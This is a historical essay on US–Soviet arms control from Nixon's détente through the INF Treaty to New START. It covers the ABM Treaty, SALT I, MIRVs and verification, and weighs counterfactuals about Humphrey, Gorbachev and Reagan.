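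Kissinger travelled secretly to Beijing in July 1971 with Pakistan's help and arranged a presidential visit, which Nixon announced a few days later. Nixon spent a week in China in February 1972 and met Mao. The two governments still disagreed over Taiwan and did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979.

Coyer (2013), in *Congress, China and the Cold War*, argues that the rapprochement would have been impossible without earlier changes of opinion in Congress, where hearings in 1965 and 1966 had reshaped the debate over China. According to recent histories he cites, the United States also made limited moves away from isolating China under Kennedy and Johnson. Congress had made it safer for a president to approach Beijing but did not oblige him to, and Nixon had argued for doing so before he was elected.

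Kissinger believed that better relations with each communist power would give him leverage over the other. "We can whipsaw the two of them if we play it boldly," he told Nixon in April 1971. This can explain only part of the arms agreement, because Moscow accepted the basic bargain more than two months before his trip to Beijing in July 1971. By then, though, an American table-tennis team had visited China, so the Soviet leaders could see that relations between Washington and Beijing were improving. The trip may have done more to bring about the Moscow summit, which Washington and Moscow announced in October 1971, three months after the trip, according to Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*.

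### What the two agreements limited

The ABM Treaty banned any defence of a whole country against long-range missiles. Each side could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of land-based missiles (Department of State, 1972). Each site could have up to 100 interceptors, and the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not combine into a wider defence. The treaty also banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States kept the site it was building in North Dakota and gave up another in Montana.

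The case for limiting missile defences rests on deterrence, the idea that neither side will attack if it expects a devastating reply. Suppose that Arvia and Belmark have 1,000 missiles each, and that a surprise attack by Arvia would destroy 900 of Belmark's. Belmark could still fire 100 back, which ought to be enough to stop Arvia from attacking. But if Arvia could shoot down 95 of those 100, it might think it could survive the reply. Belmark would foresee this and build more missiles, or in a crisis it might fire first. The State Department therefore argued in its letter that limits on ABM systems would slow the race in missiles and make nuclear war less likely.

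The other agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was a five-year freeze. According to the text in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), each side promised not to start building more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Each could add some launchers on submarines, but only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. The text gives no figures for land-based missiles, so the table uses Kieninger's.

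| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine launchers, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after replacing older ones | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| ABM interceptors allowed (ABM Treaty) | 200 | 200 |

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles of both kinds. But it left out bombers, in which the Americans were well ahead, and did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it a holding action, meant to allow time to negotiate a fuller treaty.

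Missile size was a harder problem. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would put heavy missiles into silos built for light ones. *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes a transcript of the summit in which Brezhnev said irritably, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes." The two sides agreed that silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but they could not agree on what a heavy missile was. The American delegation published its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union later put a much bigger missile, the SS-19, into converted silos, and many Americans felt cheated.

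### Multiple warheads

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. The United States first tested them on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Part of the justification was that many warheads arriving together could overwhelm an ABM system.

MIRVs make it more tempting to attack first. Suppose Arvia needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each of its 1,000 missiles, it could destroy only 500 of Belmark's silos and would have no missiles left. If each missile carried ten warheads, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000 silos and Arvia would have 800 missiles in reserve. (In practice both superpowers also had missiles on submarines, which were much harder to find.)

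In 1969 a ban on flight tests, which satellites and radar could detect, could still have stopped this. After a country finished testing, nobody could tell from above whether a missile had one warhead or several. Smith, who also headed the government's arms control agency, therefore proposed that both countries stop where they were. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, called for a pause in testing. Kissinger advised Nixon that a pause would limit his options, and the tests went on.

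Nixon and Kissinger counted on American technology to make up for the larger number of Soviet missiles. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700. That lead did not last, because Moscow began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and it more or less did.

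### The environmental agreement

On 23 May 1972, three days before the arms agreements were signed, Nixon and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, signed an agreement on environmental protection. It listed eleven subjects for joint work, from air and water pollution to earthquake prediction and the effect of environmental change on climate. A joint committee was to meet once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow, to approve projects and exchanges of scientists.

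The agreement did not require either country to reduce pollution, so there was little to verify and nothing for the Senate to fight over. Almost any president on good terms with Moscow could have signed it. It was one of several agreements signed that week, on subjects such as health, space and science. Together they suited Nixon's wish to give the Soviet leaders more to lose from a quarrel. The scientists kept working together, on a smaller scale, after détente had collapsed.

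### Would Humphrey have signed?

Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, won 42.7 percent of the vote in 1968 to Nixon's 43.4, according to APM Reports' *Hubert H. Humphrey*. A Humphrey presidency would have required only a small change to history, which is the kind of counterfactual Levy recommends.

Humphrey would have inherited a negotiating position that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had already approved, and had no reason to spend most of a year replacing it. He would have faced the same Soviet leaders, who wanted to limit ABM systems, and the same Senate, half of which wanted to get rid of them. He also favoured arms control. In May 1971 Kissinger advised Nixon not to call the new agreement a "freeze", because the word might remind people of an earlier proposal by Humphrey. An ABM treaty therefore seems likely under Humphrey, perhaps a year or more earlier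 than under Nixon.

Moscow preferred an ABM treaty without limits on offensive missiles, and some American officials and experts were ready to accept one. Humphrey might have agreed with them, but Nixon insisted on both. The missile limits he obtained were modest, since the Soviet Union could finish the silos it had already begun and the freeze lasted only five years.

Humphrey might also have tried to ban MIRVs. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who helped prepare for the talks, argues that Johnson and his secretary of state would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and ABM systems. Their instructions to the delegation had left the possibility open. But Johnson had started the MIRV programme, and his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs opposed stopping it. It is also unclear whether Moscow would have agreed. In April 1970 the American delegation offered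 a MIRV ban, but with on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet counter-offer would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. A ban would have been more likely under Humphrey than under Nixon, but probably still unlikely.

Humphrey would then have had to get any treaty through the Senate, which approved Nixon's by 88 votes to 2. The encyclopedia entry *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* notes that Nixon had attacked Johnson in 1968 for considering giving up American nuclear superiority. Republicans would surely have attacked Humphrey in the same way, and some political scientists think hawks like Nixon find it easier to make peace because they are less exposed to such attacks. But a Senate that had come within one vote of stopping Safeguard was unlikely to reject a treaty limiting missile defences.

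The opening to China is the part of the record that depended most on Nixon. Republicans, including Nixon, had spent twenty years accusing the Democrats of losing China to the communists, and Humphrey as president would have had to face that charge in an election. Unlike Nixon, he had not planned an approach to Beijing. But the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union would have continued, and some later president would probably have taken advantage of it.

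Nixon's victory probably made little difference to whether the superpowers limited their missile defences. It had more effect on when they did so and on what the agreements left out. His decision to continue testing MIRVs may have mattered more than any agreement he signed.

### The end of détente and of the treaty

The Interim Agreement was supposed to give the two countries time to negotiate something better. Nixon resigned over Watergate in August 1974. His successor, Gerald Ford, agreed on the outline of a new treaty with Brezhnev that November, but disputes inside his administration kept him from completing it. Conservatives said that Nixon and Kissinger had given away American superiority, and the charge became easier to believe as the Soviet Union added warheads. SALT II, the treaty that eventually followed, never came into force, and détente was over by the end of 1979.

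The ABM Treaty lasted much longer. In 1974 the two countries reduced the permitted sites from two to one each, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*. In 1976 the United States shut down its only site, in North Dakota, after only a few months of full operation. Smith had formally stated in 1972 that the United States would have grounds to leave the treaty if there was no fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. The United States stayed in the treaty even though no such agreement was reached in that time.

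The five presidents after Nixon kept the treaty. In September 2000 Bill Clinton, under pressure to build a defence against small numbers of missiles from countries such as North Korea, left the decision to his successor. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 without a Senate vote. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that work began a few days later on an ABM test site in Alaska that the treaty would have forbidden. Bush argued that the treaty belonged to a conflict that was over, and the Soviet Union had indeed dissolved ten years earlier.

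## Gorbachev, Reagan and the INF Treaty

More than eight years passed between SALT II and the next major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. SALT I had only frozen the number of missile launchers, while the INF Treaty required both countries to destroy an entire class of missiles. Reagan had been president for almost seven years by then, and Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for less than three.

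### The zero option and the walkout

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe from Soviet territory. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton cite a Communist Party official who said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made the decision among themselves, with the missile factories pushing hard for it (in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, edited by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021). NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. Soviet leaders worried most about the 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles among them. NATO's experts put the Pershing II's flight time at 15 to 20 minutes, but Soviet warning systems might need 10 of those minutes to detect a launch.

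In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile, a proposal that became known as the zero option. According to Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, Reagan meant it, but the Pentagon saw it as a public relations gesture and expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, since it would have had to scrap missiles already in the field while the Americans gave up only missiles they had not yet deployed. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Leonid Brezhnev in November 1982, offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had. That would have ruled out any American missiles there, and NATO refused to count British and French weapons.

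Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the new missiles in Western Europe, and in the United States a campaign for a nuclear "freeze" gained support from the churches. In April 1982 a National Security Council report called antinuclear feeling the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". The marches did not stop the missiles, which began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation then walked out of the talks in Geneva. The protesters probably had more influence on what NATO asked for. Governments facing large crowds could defend the missiles more easily if they had offered to cancel them. Having asked for zero in public, they would also find it awkward to refuse if Moscow agreed.

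### Reagan's change of tone

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme for space-based defences against missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and in November the KGB warned the Kremlin that a NATO exercise might be cover for a surprise attack. Suri considers 1983 the most dangerous year of the Cold War after 1962, and thinks the fear of war pushed people in both capitals towards peace.

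In a speech in January 1984 Reagan imagined an American couple and a Russian couple meeting and finding they wanted much the same things. He wrote that he had been surprised to learn, over three years in office, that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans". The historian Beth Fischer once described this period as a reversal in his policy. She now argues that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along and had built up American forces to make Moscow bargain.

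Other evidence suggests that the change went beyond one speech. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, describes a breakfast in November 1983 at which senior officials, including the hawkish defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, agreed not to seek military superiority or the collapse of the Soviet system. Whether Reagan had changed his mind or only his tone, Gorbachev can't have been the reason, because he did not take power until March 1985.

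George Shultz, secretary of state from 1982, did much of the practical work. He rejected the strict linkage of the Nixon years and made agreements where he could. In January 1985 he persuaded the Soviet Union to return to arms talks. Konstantin Chernenko still led the country, with Andrei Gromyko as foreign minister, so the old guard was at least willing to negotiate again.

### The Politburo's choice in March 1985

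Chernenko died on 10 March 1985, and the Politburo chose Gorbachev the next day. The other possible successors historians usually mention are Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old head of the Moscow party, and Grigory Romanov, who oversaw the arms industry. Gromyko, who would soon lose the foreign ministry, proposed Gorbachev, and nobody put forward a rival. One member told the meeting that questions of economic development "will not wait". The Politburo therefore knew it was choosing a reformer of some kind, but there is little sign that it wanted a new foreign policy.

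Gorbachev was 54 when he came to power, and the first Soviet leader too young to have served in the Second World War. Khrushchev's 1956 speech against Stalin had made a deep impression on him, as had his own visits to Western countries in the 1970s and early 1980s. He had little experience of arms control. In his "new thinking", he argued that capitalist and communist states did not have to be enemies, and that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by frightening other countries. On this view, it needed enough weapons to defend itself, but not as many as its rivals in every category.

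Much of Gorbachev's new thinking came from officials and academics who had held such views for years. In 1982 Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official, outlined a policy that included leaving Afghanistan and removing the SS-20s from Europe. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko did not adopt it. Gorbachev made Chernyaev his main foreign policy adviser in February 1986. English, the critic of Brooks and Wohlforth, traces the new thinking to decades of contact between Soviet intellectuals and the West. If he is right, the change of leader mattered more because Gorbachev promoted people who already had a new policy than because he devised one himself.

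### Geneva and Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. Gorbachev offered to halve both sides' nuclear arsenals if the United States gave up SDI, which he said would let the Americans strike first without fear of retaliation. Reagan said it was a shield and he would share it. "Do you take us for idiots?" Gorbachev asked him. They made no deal on weapons, but they agreed to meet again and jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

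On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Savranskaya and Blanton show that it came from the military, not his reforming advisers. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had ordered a few experts to draft it in secret in the spring of 1985. The General Staff had long had doubts about nuclear war. Its plans for Europe called for an advance of 150 kilometres a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a radioactive battlefield would advance less than 50 and that most of them would die. Abolishing nuclear weapons would also leave the Soviet Union with its advantage in conventional forces, which Akhromeyev had very much in mind.

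Some of Reagan's advisers wanted to dismiss the plan as a stunt. Reagan told them to say that the United States shared its overall goals and wanted to work out the details. But most of the allies and most of the Pentagon opposed abolition. Reagan's reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded and spread fallout over much of Europe. Gorbachev told the Politburo that this was "just a puff" compared with nuclear war. The accident made him more eager for an agreement, but it would have shaken any Soviet leader.

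By September Gorbachev was impatient with the talks and proposed a quick meeting, which took place in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. He again offered to halve long-range weapons. He also dropped the demand to count British and French weapons and agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The two leaders agreed that each country could keep 100 of these missiles elsewhere. On the second afternoon they discussed abolishing either all ballistic missiles or all nuclear weapons, though the minutes don't make clear which. But Gorbachev had offered everything as one package, on the condition that the United States confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused.

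On 30 October the Politburo decided it could accept SDI tests anywhere except in space, but it planned to keep this secret until the Americans explained what they meant by a laboratory. Shultz wanted to let negotiators discuss which tests were allowed, but Weinberger persuaded Reagan not to accept any new limits, so the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, never revealed the concession. The two governments may have been closer to a much larger agreement that autumn than either knew.

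### Untying the package

Gorbachev grew less afraid of SDI over the winter. Soviet scientists told him it would not work. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, argued publicly for a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Meanwhile Reagan was losing power. In November 1986 his party lost the Senate, and newspapers revealed that his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

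On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote to him that the package of linked arms proposals now constrained only Moscow. He argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president, he should soon sign one on intermediate-range missiles first. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. The same two leaders had met at Reykjavik. When a leader reverses course in office, it suggests that conditions have changed, so Soviet money troubles and Reagan's shrinking time in office deserve some of the credit. But Gorbachev had also learned, and a different leader might have kept the package and waited for the next president.

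Shultz flew to Moscow in April. He wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles, which could travel between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had about 160 of these deployed and the United States had none. Gorbachev offered to abolish them as well, which became the second zero. Shultz's instructions did not allow him to accept, so he had to argue for America's right to build some first.

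Shultz also wanted the treaty to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviet army called the Oka. The Soviet Union had tested it only to 400 kilometres, so on paper it fell outside the treaty. Gorbachev gave it up anyway. He and Shevardnadze left Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting and called him in once the talk had moved on to long-range weapons. The next day's newspapers made it look as if he had been there throughout and had agreed. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". Documents that became available later show that the Oka's designers and a few senior officers knew it could fly further than 400 kilometres, so Shultz's demand was more reasonable than the marshals claimed.

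Gorbachev then had some luck when Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a small plane through the Soviet air defences on 28 May and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire Sokolov and about 150 other senior officers. In July the Politburo approved a double zero for both Europe and Asia, so neither country would keep the 100 warheads it had been allowed at Reykjavik.

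The allies also had to agree. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, thought the deal would weaken nuclear deterrence, and NATO did not approve the second zero until June. In August Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, promised to scrap his country's own Pershing IA missiles, whose warheads the Americans controlled. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, and it came into force on 1 June.

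### What the treaty required

The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever kind of warhead they carried. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. Both countries had three years to destroy their missiles and launchers. Gassert and colleagues give these totals:

| United States | Destroyed | Soviet Union | Destroyed |
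|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 234 | SS-20 | 654 |
| Ground-launched cruise missiles | 443 | SS-4 | 149 |
| Pershing IA | 169 | SS-5 | 6 |
| | | SSC-X-4 cruise missiles | 80 |
| | | SS-12 | 718 |
| | | SS-23 (Oka) | 239 |
| **Total** | **846** | **Total** | **1,846** |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and because each SS-20 had three warheads, the difference in warheads was even greater. The 2,692 missiles destroyed made up only 3 or 4 percent of the two arsenals. Each country could also remove and reuse the warheads.

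Satellites had been enough to verify SALT I, which counted silos and submarines. Mobile missiles can be hidden in a forest or a shed, so the INF Treaty required on-site inspections. Inspectors first checked each side's declared numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could then visit declared sites for thirteen years, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. Once they named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there. The Americans could also keep a permanent team outside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets could keep one outside the plant at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of its stages looked like a stage of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors checked what left the plant.

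Moscow had always treated inspection as spying and had refused American proposals for it under Eisenhower and Nixon. Secrecy had military value for a country that thought it was weaker than it looked, and Soviet leaders who remembered the German invasion of 1941 did not want foreigners counting their weapons. But in March 1987 Gorbachev's government proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Americans were unwilling to go that far, since they would have had to let Soviet inspectors in as well.

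Accepting unequal cuts was just as much of a departure. Soviet negotiators had insisted for years on equal numbers and equal reductions, because parity with the United States was the great achievement of the Brezhnev period. Gorbachev thought the forces left after the cuts mattered more than which side had cut more. He gave up missiles that could not reach the American mainland (apart from Alaska), and in return the United States gave up missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in minutes. He later wrote that the treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head. By that reasoning, the treaty was a good bargain, and it would have been one before 1985 too, once the Pershing IIs were in place.

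### How much the economy explains

Brooks and Wohlforth make the best case for a structural explanation. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s while the military kept taking a huge share of output, which Hunt and Reynolds put at 20 or 30 percent. US intelligence estimates were lower, but still more than twice the US figure of about 6 percent. Meanwhile, Western and Japanese companies were increasingly sharing research and production across borders, and the Soviet bloc had almost no part in this. Each year of confrontation therefore harmed Moscow more than the year before, because it fell further behind in fields such as microelectronics that also mattered for weapons.

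Gorbachev himself said something similar a week before Reykjavik, when he warned his advisers that without compromises they would lose an arms race, because "we are presently at the limit of our capabilities". His government thought that even a limited response to SDI would cost 30 to 40 billion dollars, and the war in Afghanistan was costing another 4 billion a year.

The INF Treaty saved the Soviet Union very little money, because the missiles were already paid for and the Oka was expensive to destroy. Economic pressure gave Moscow a strong reason to improve relations with the West, and an arms treaty was one way to do so. But it doesn't explain why Moscow accepted twice the cuts the United States made, and inspectors at its factory gates, when a more even agreement would also have reduced tension. A poorer country might also have become more determined to keep its weapons, as North Korea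 has.

Akhromeyev is a useful test of the argument about "old thinkers", because he was a loyal soldier of the old school with no taste for new thinking. His 1985 plan shows that such an officer could see the need for deep cuts, which supports Brooks and Wohlforth. But he opposed giving up the Oka, and the military accepted that concession only about a week before the Washington summit, after party officials had threatened to discipline its critics. The pressure on Moscow moved Akhromeyev and Gorbachev in the same direction up to a point, but Gorbachev went further.

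Soviet officials disagree about how much SDI mattered, and some have given conflicting accounts. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, wrote that in 1983 the leadership "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". He also wrote, in a passage that Leffler uses, that SDI led to only a small rise in Soviet military spending. In 1999 Gorbachev said, "We were not afraid of SDI." That is hard to reconcile with Reykjavik, where he gave up what would have been the biggest arms agreement in history because Reagan would not confine SDI testing to laboratories. He was probably afraid of it in 1986 and much less so by the following spring, which would mean that SDI did more to delay the INF Treaty than to bring it about.

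### Andropov, Chernenko and the men who might have been chosen

NATO's missiles, the slowing Soviet economy and the General Staff's doubts all predated Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985, and Reagan had been speaking more gently for over a year. Under Andropov, who led for fifteen months, and Chernenko, who led for thirteen, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks and later agreed to resume them. This suggests that Gorbachev made the difference, but his predecessors' poor health weakens the evidence. Andropov's kidneys failed within months of his taking office, and Chernenko was already very ill when he succeeded him. A healthy leader with the same opinions might have done more.

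Andropov is harder to judge. He had promoted Gorbachev and other younger men, and he knew more about the state of the economy than most of his colleagues. But he had also been one of the three who pushed for the invasion of Afghanistan, and his offer on intermediate-range missiles kept to the old principle of matching the other side's numbers. If he had lived to 1987, he might have agreed to a ceiling on missiles in Europe, but nothing he said suggests he would have let American inspectors live outside Votkinsk.

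The political scientist Archie Brown argues that nobody else in the Politburo of 1985 would have done what Gorbachev did. In *Leadership and the End of the Cold War*, Breslauer and Lebow (2004) imagined other leaders in Moscow and Washington and found it hard to reach the same outcome without Gorbachev. Leffler calls Gorbachev the principal figure and Reagan his "minor, yet indispensable partner". He points out that the United States had been strong and the Soviet economy weak at other times, yet the Cold War had continued.

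If the Politburo had chosen Grishin, he would have inherited the talks that Shultz had just restarted, and Gromyko would probably have stayed at the foreign ministry. Akhromeyev's experts could still have drafted their plan to abolish nuclear weapons, and Grishin might have published it as propaganda. But he had no quarrel with the generals and no circle of reformers to promote, and he would have been 73 by the end of 1987. The two sides would probably have spent some years bargaining slowly over equal limits.

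Romanov was younger and more vigorous, and knew from his work with the arms industry what the weapons cost. That knowledge might have made him more willing to cut them, but the same work tied him to the people who built them, whom Gorbachev had to go around in April 1987. Under either man the Soviet economy could probably have carried the burden into the 1990s, if badly. Nobody can say what would have happened then, and Levy advises stopping at the short-term effects. A treaty limiting intermediate-range missiles was possible without Gorbachev, but almost certainly not one abolishing them by 1987 on such unequal terms.

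Reagan seems to have mattered, but less than Gorbachev. In March 1981 a gunman's bullet stopped about an inch from his heart. If he had died, George H. W. Bush would have become president. Bush did not share Reagan's dream of abolishing nuclear weapons, and after he became president in 1989 he spent months reviewing policy before dealing seriously with Gorbachev. He might never have proposed the zero option, although West Germany was pressing for something like it. But if Bush had been in office in 1987 and Moscow had offered to destroy 1,846 missiles in exchange for 846 American ones, it is hard to believe he would have refused.

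Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the missiles would never have been removed if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other, after four decades in which each new weapon had fed suspicion of the other side's plans. The two men did like each other, and at Geneva their private talks ran much longer than planned. But Reagan told a friend in May 1987 that he still believed he was dealing with an "evil empire", and Congress nearly stopped Shultz's April visit because of reports of Soviet spying at the American embassy. Two governments that trusted each other would not have needed such elaborate inspections. By 1987 each leader had a narrower confidence that the other wanted an agreement and could deliver one.

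### Why each leader wanted to deal with the other

Goldfien classes Reagan as a democratic hawk and Gorbachev as an autocratic dove, and argues that this made each valuable to the other. In July 1986 Richard Nixon visited Moscow and urged Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president. Gorbachev apparently needed little persuading. After Reagan's death in 2004, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Gorbachev doubted that he could have achieved as much with a different kind of leader.

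Yakovlev's memorandum is better evidence of what Gorbachev thought in 1987 than a posthumous tribute written seventeen years later, because it dates from the week of the decision. Yakovlev also argued from American politics, warning about the strength of the Republican right and the coming election. Moscow evidently thought that a treaty with Reagan was worth making concessions for and that the chance might not last.

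American opinion supports this reading. Approval of Jimmy Carter's policy towards Moscow fell as he sought cooperation, whereas approval of Reagan's rose when he began to negotiate. Few people could believe that Reagan was soft on communism, though he still faced critics on the right. At Reykjavik he told Gorbachev that they were already "kicking his brains out", and Henry Kissinger and others later attacked the treaty.

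Reagan wanted a Soviet leader who was willing to compromise. He left Geneva thinking that Gorbachev was less rigid than earlier Soviet leaders and might make some practical agreements. Gorbachev was also popular with American voters, which made it easier for Reagan to deal with him. By the time Gorbachev arrived in Washington to sign the treaty, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60 percent thought him different from Brezhnev and Khrushchev.

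Reagan worried about Gorbachev's position among his colleagues, but Goldfien finds no sign that he worried about Soviet public opinion blocking an agreement. Reagan told his advisers that they must not make Gorbachev "eat crow" or look as if he had given up everything, and that there should be no talk of winners and losers. Gorbachev was unelected and could ignore the voters, but he still had to deal with the Politburo and the army. In late 1986 he complained that his generals were "hissing among themselves" about disarmament. Reagan's care probably helped Gorbachev, who was making most of the concessions.

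### The end of the treaty

Both countries had destroyed the missiles covered by the treaty by the end of May 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and Russia took over its obligations. Inspections ended on schedule in May 2001.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Obama kept the United States in the treaty, but in October 2018 Donald Trump said he would leave it. He did not need a Senate vote to withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 after six months' notice.

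The change of president clearly affected the timing, but by then Russia was also deploying the missile, and China, which had never been a party to the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Gassert and colleagues suggest that future historians may see the treaty as a casualty of Russian and American efforts to contain China. Gorbachev and Reagan could leave China out because it did not seem an urgent concern in 1987.

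No agreement has replaced the treaty. The United States tested a previously banned type of ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, and in April 2024 it sent launchers for such missiles to the Philippines. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia had promised after 2019 not to deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by that promise.

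## Obama, Medvedev and the New START treaty

START I covered the long-range weapons that the INF Treaty did not. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union broke up. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a much shorter treaty in Moscow, which set a lower limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads but had no inspections of its own. Both governments relied on START I's inspections instead, and START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009.

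Bush and Putin promised in April 2008 to work on a legally binding successor, but they had not agreed on what it should cover. Washington wanted to limit only warheads, while Moscow also wanted to limit missiles and bombers. In August Russia fought a five-day war with Georgia, a small neighbour that hoped to join NATO, and then recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states. Bush withdrew a civil nuclear agreement with Russia from Congress, and NATO suspended its regular meetings with Moscow. When Barack Obama took office in January 2009, he had less than eleven months to replace the treaty.

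### The reset and the Prague speech

In February 2009 Vice President Joe Biden told a conference in Munich that it was time to press the reset button with Russia, and the policy became known as the reset. The Obama administration would cooperate with Moscow on arms, Afghanistan and Iran without first settling the dispute over Georgia. George Shultz had taken much the same approach in the 1980s, whereas Kissinger's policy of linkage had made progress on one issue depend on Soviet conduct on others.

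Obama's counterpart was Dmitry Medvedev, who had succeeded Putin as president in May 2008. Putin became prime minister and kept much of his power. Obama and Medvedev met in London on 1 April 2009 and told their negotiators to start work on a new treaty.

Four days later, in Prague, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, though he said this might not happen in his lifetime. He promised a new treaty with Russia by the end of the year. He also said he would try to get the United States to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, and seek another treaty to end the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. He wanted to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. These promises became known as the Prague agenda. North Korea had launched a long-range rocket a few hours before he spoke.

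Missile defence was again the main obstacle. Bush had planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, to stop long-range missiles from Iran. Moscow said the system could one day be used against its own missiles, and the day after Obama's election Medvedev threatened to put short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, next to Poland. On 17 September 2009 Obama cancelled the plan, saying that Iran's shorter-range missiles were the more urgent danger. He chose smaller interceptors instead, to be based on ships at first and later on land in Romania and Poland. He denied that this was a concession to Russia, but Medvedev welcomed it, and it made the treaty easier to finish. The decision only postponed the argument, however, and Moscow later complained about the launchers in Romania during the dispute over the INF Treaty.

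The negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Anatoly Antonov, missed the December deadline. START I expired, and the American inspectors left the missile plant at Votkinsk. Obama and Medvedev settled several of the remaining disputes themselves by telephone and signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010.

### What New START limited

The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and a combined 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could have 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Woolf (2010) notes in *The New START Treaty* that the two countries had seven years to make the reductions and that the treaty would last ten years.

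START I assigned each type of missile a set number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can each carry three warheads, but each carries only one. Under a rule like START I's, the country would be counted as having 300 warheads, and under New START it would be counted as having 100. The newer rule is more accurate, but inspectors can apply it only if they can look at individual missiles.

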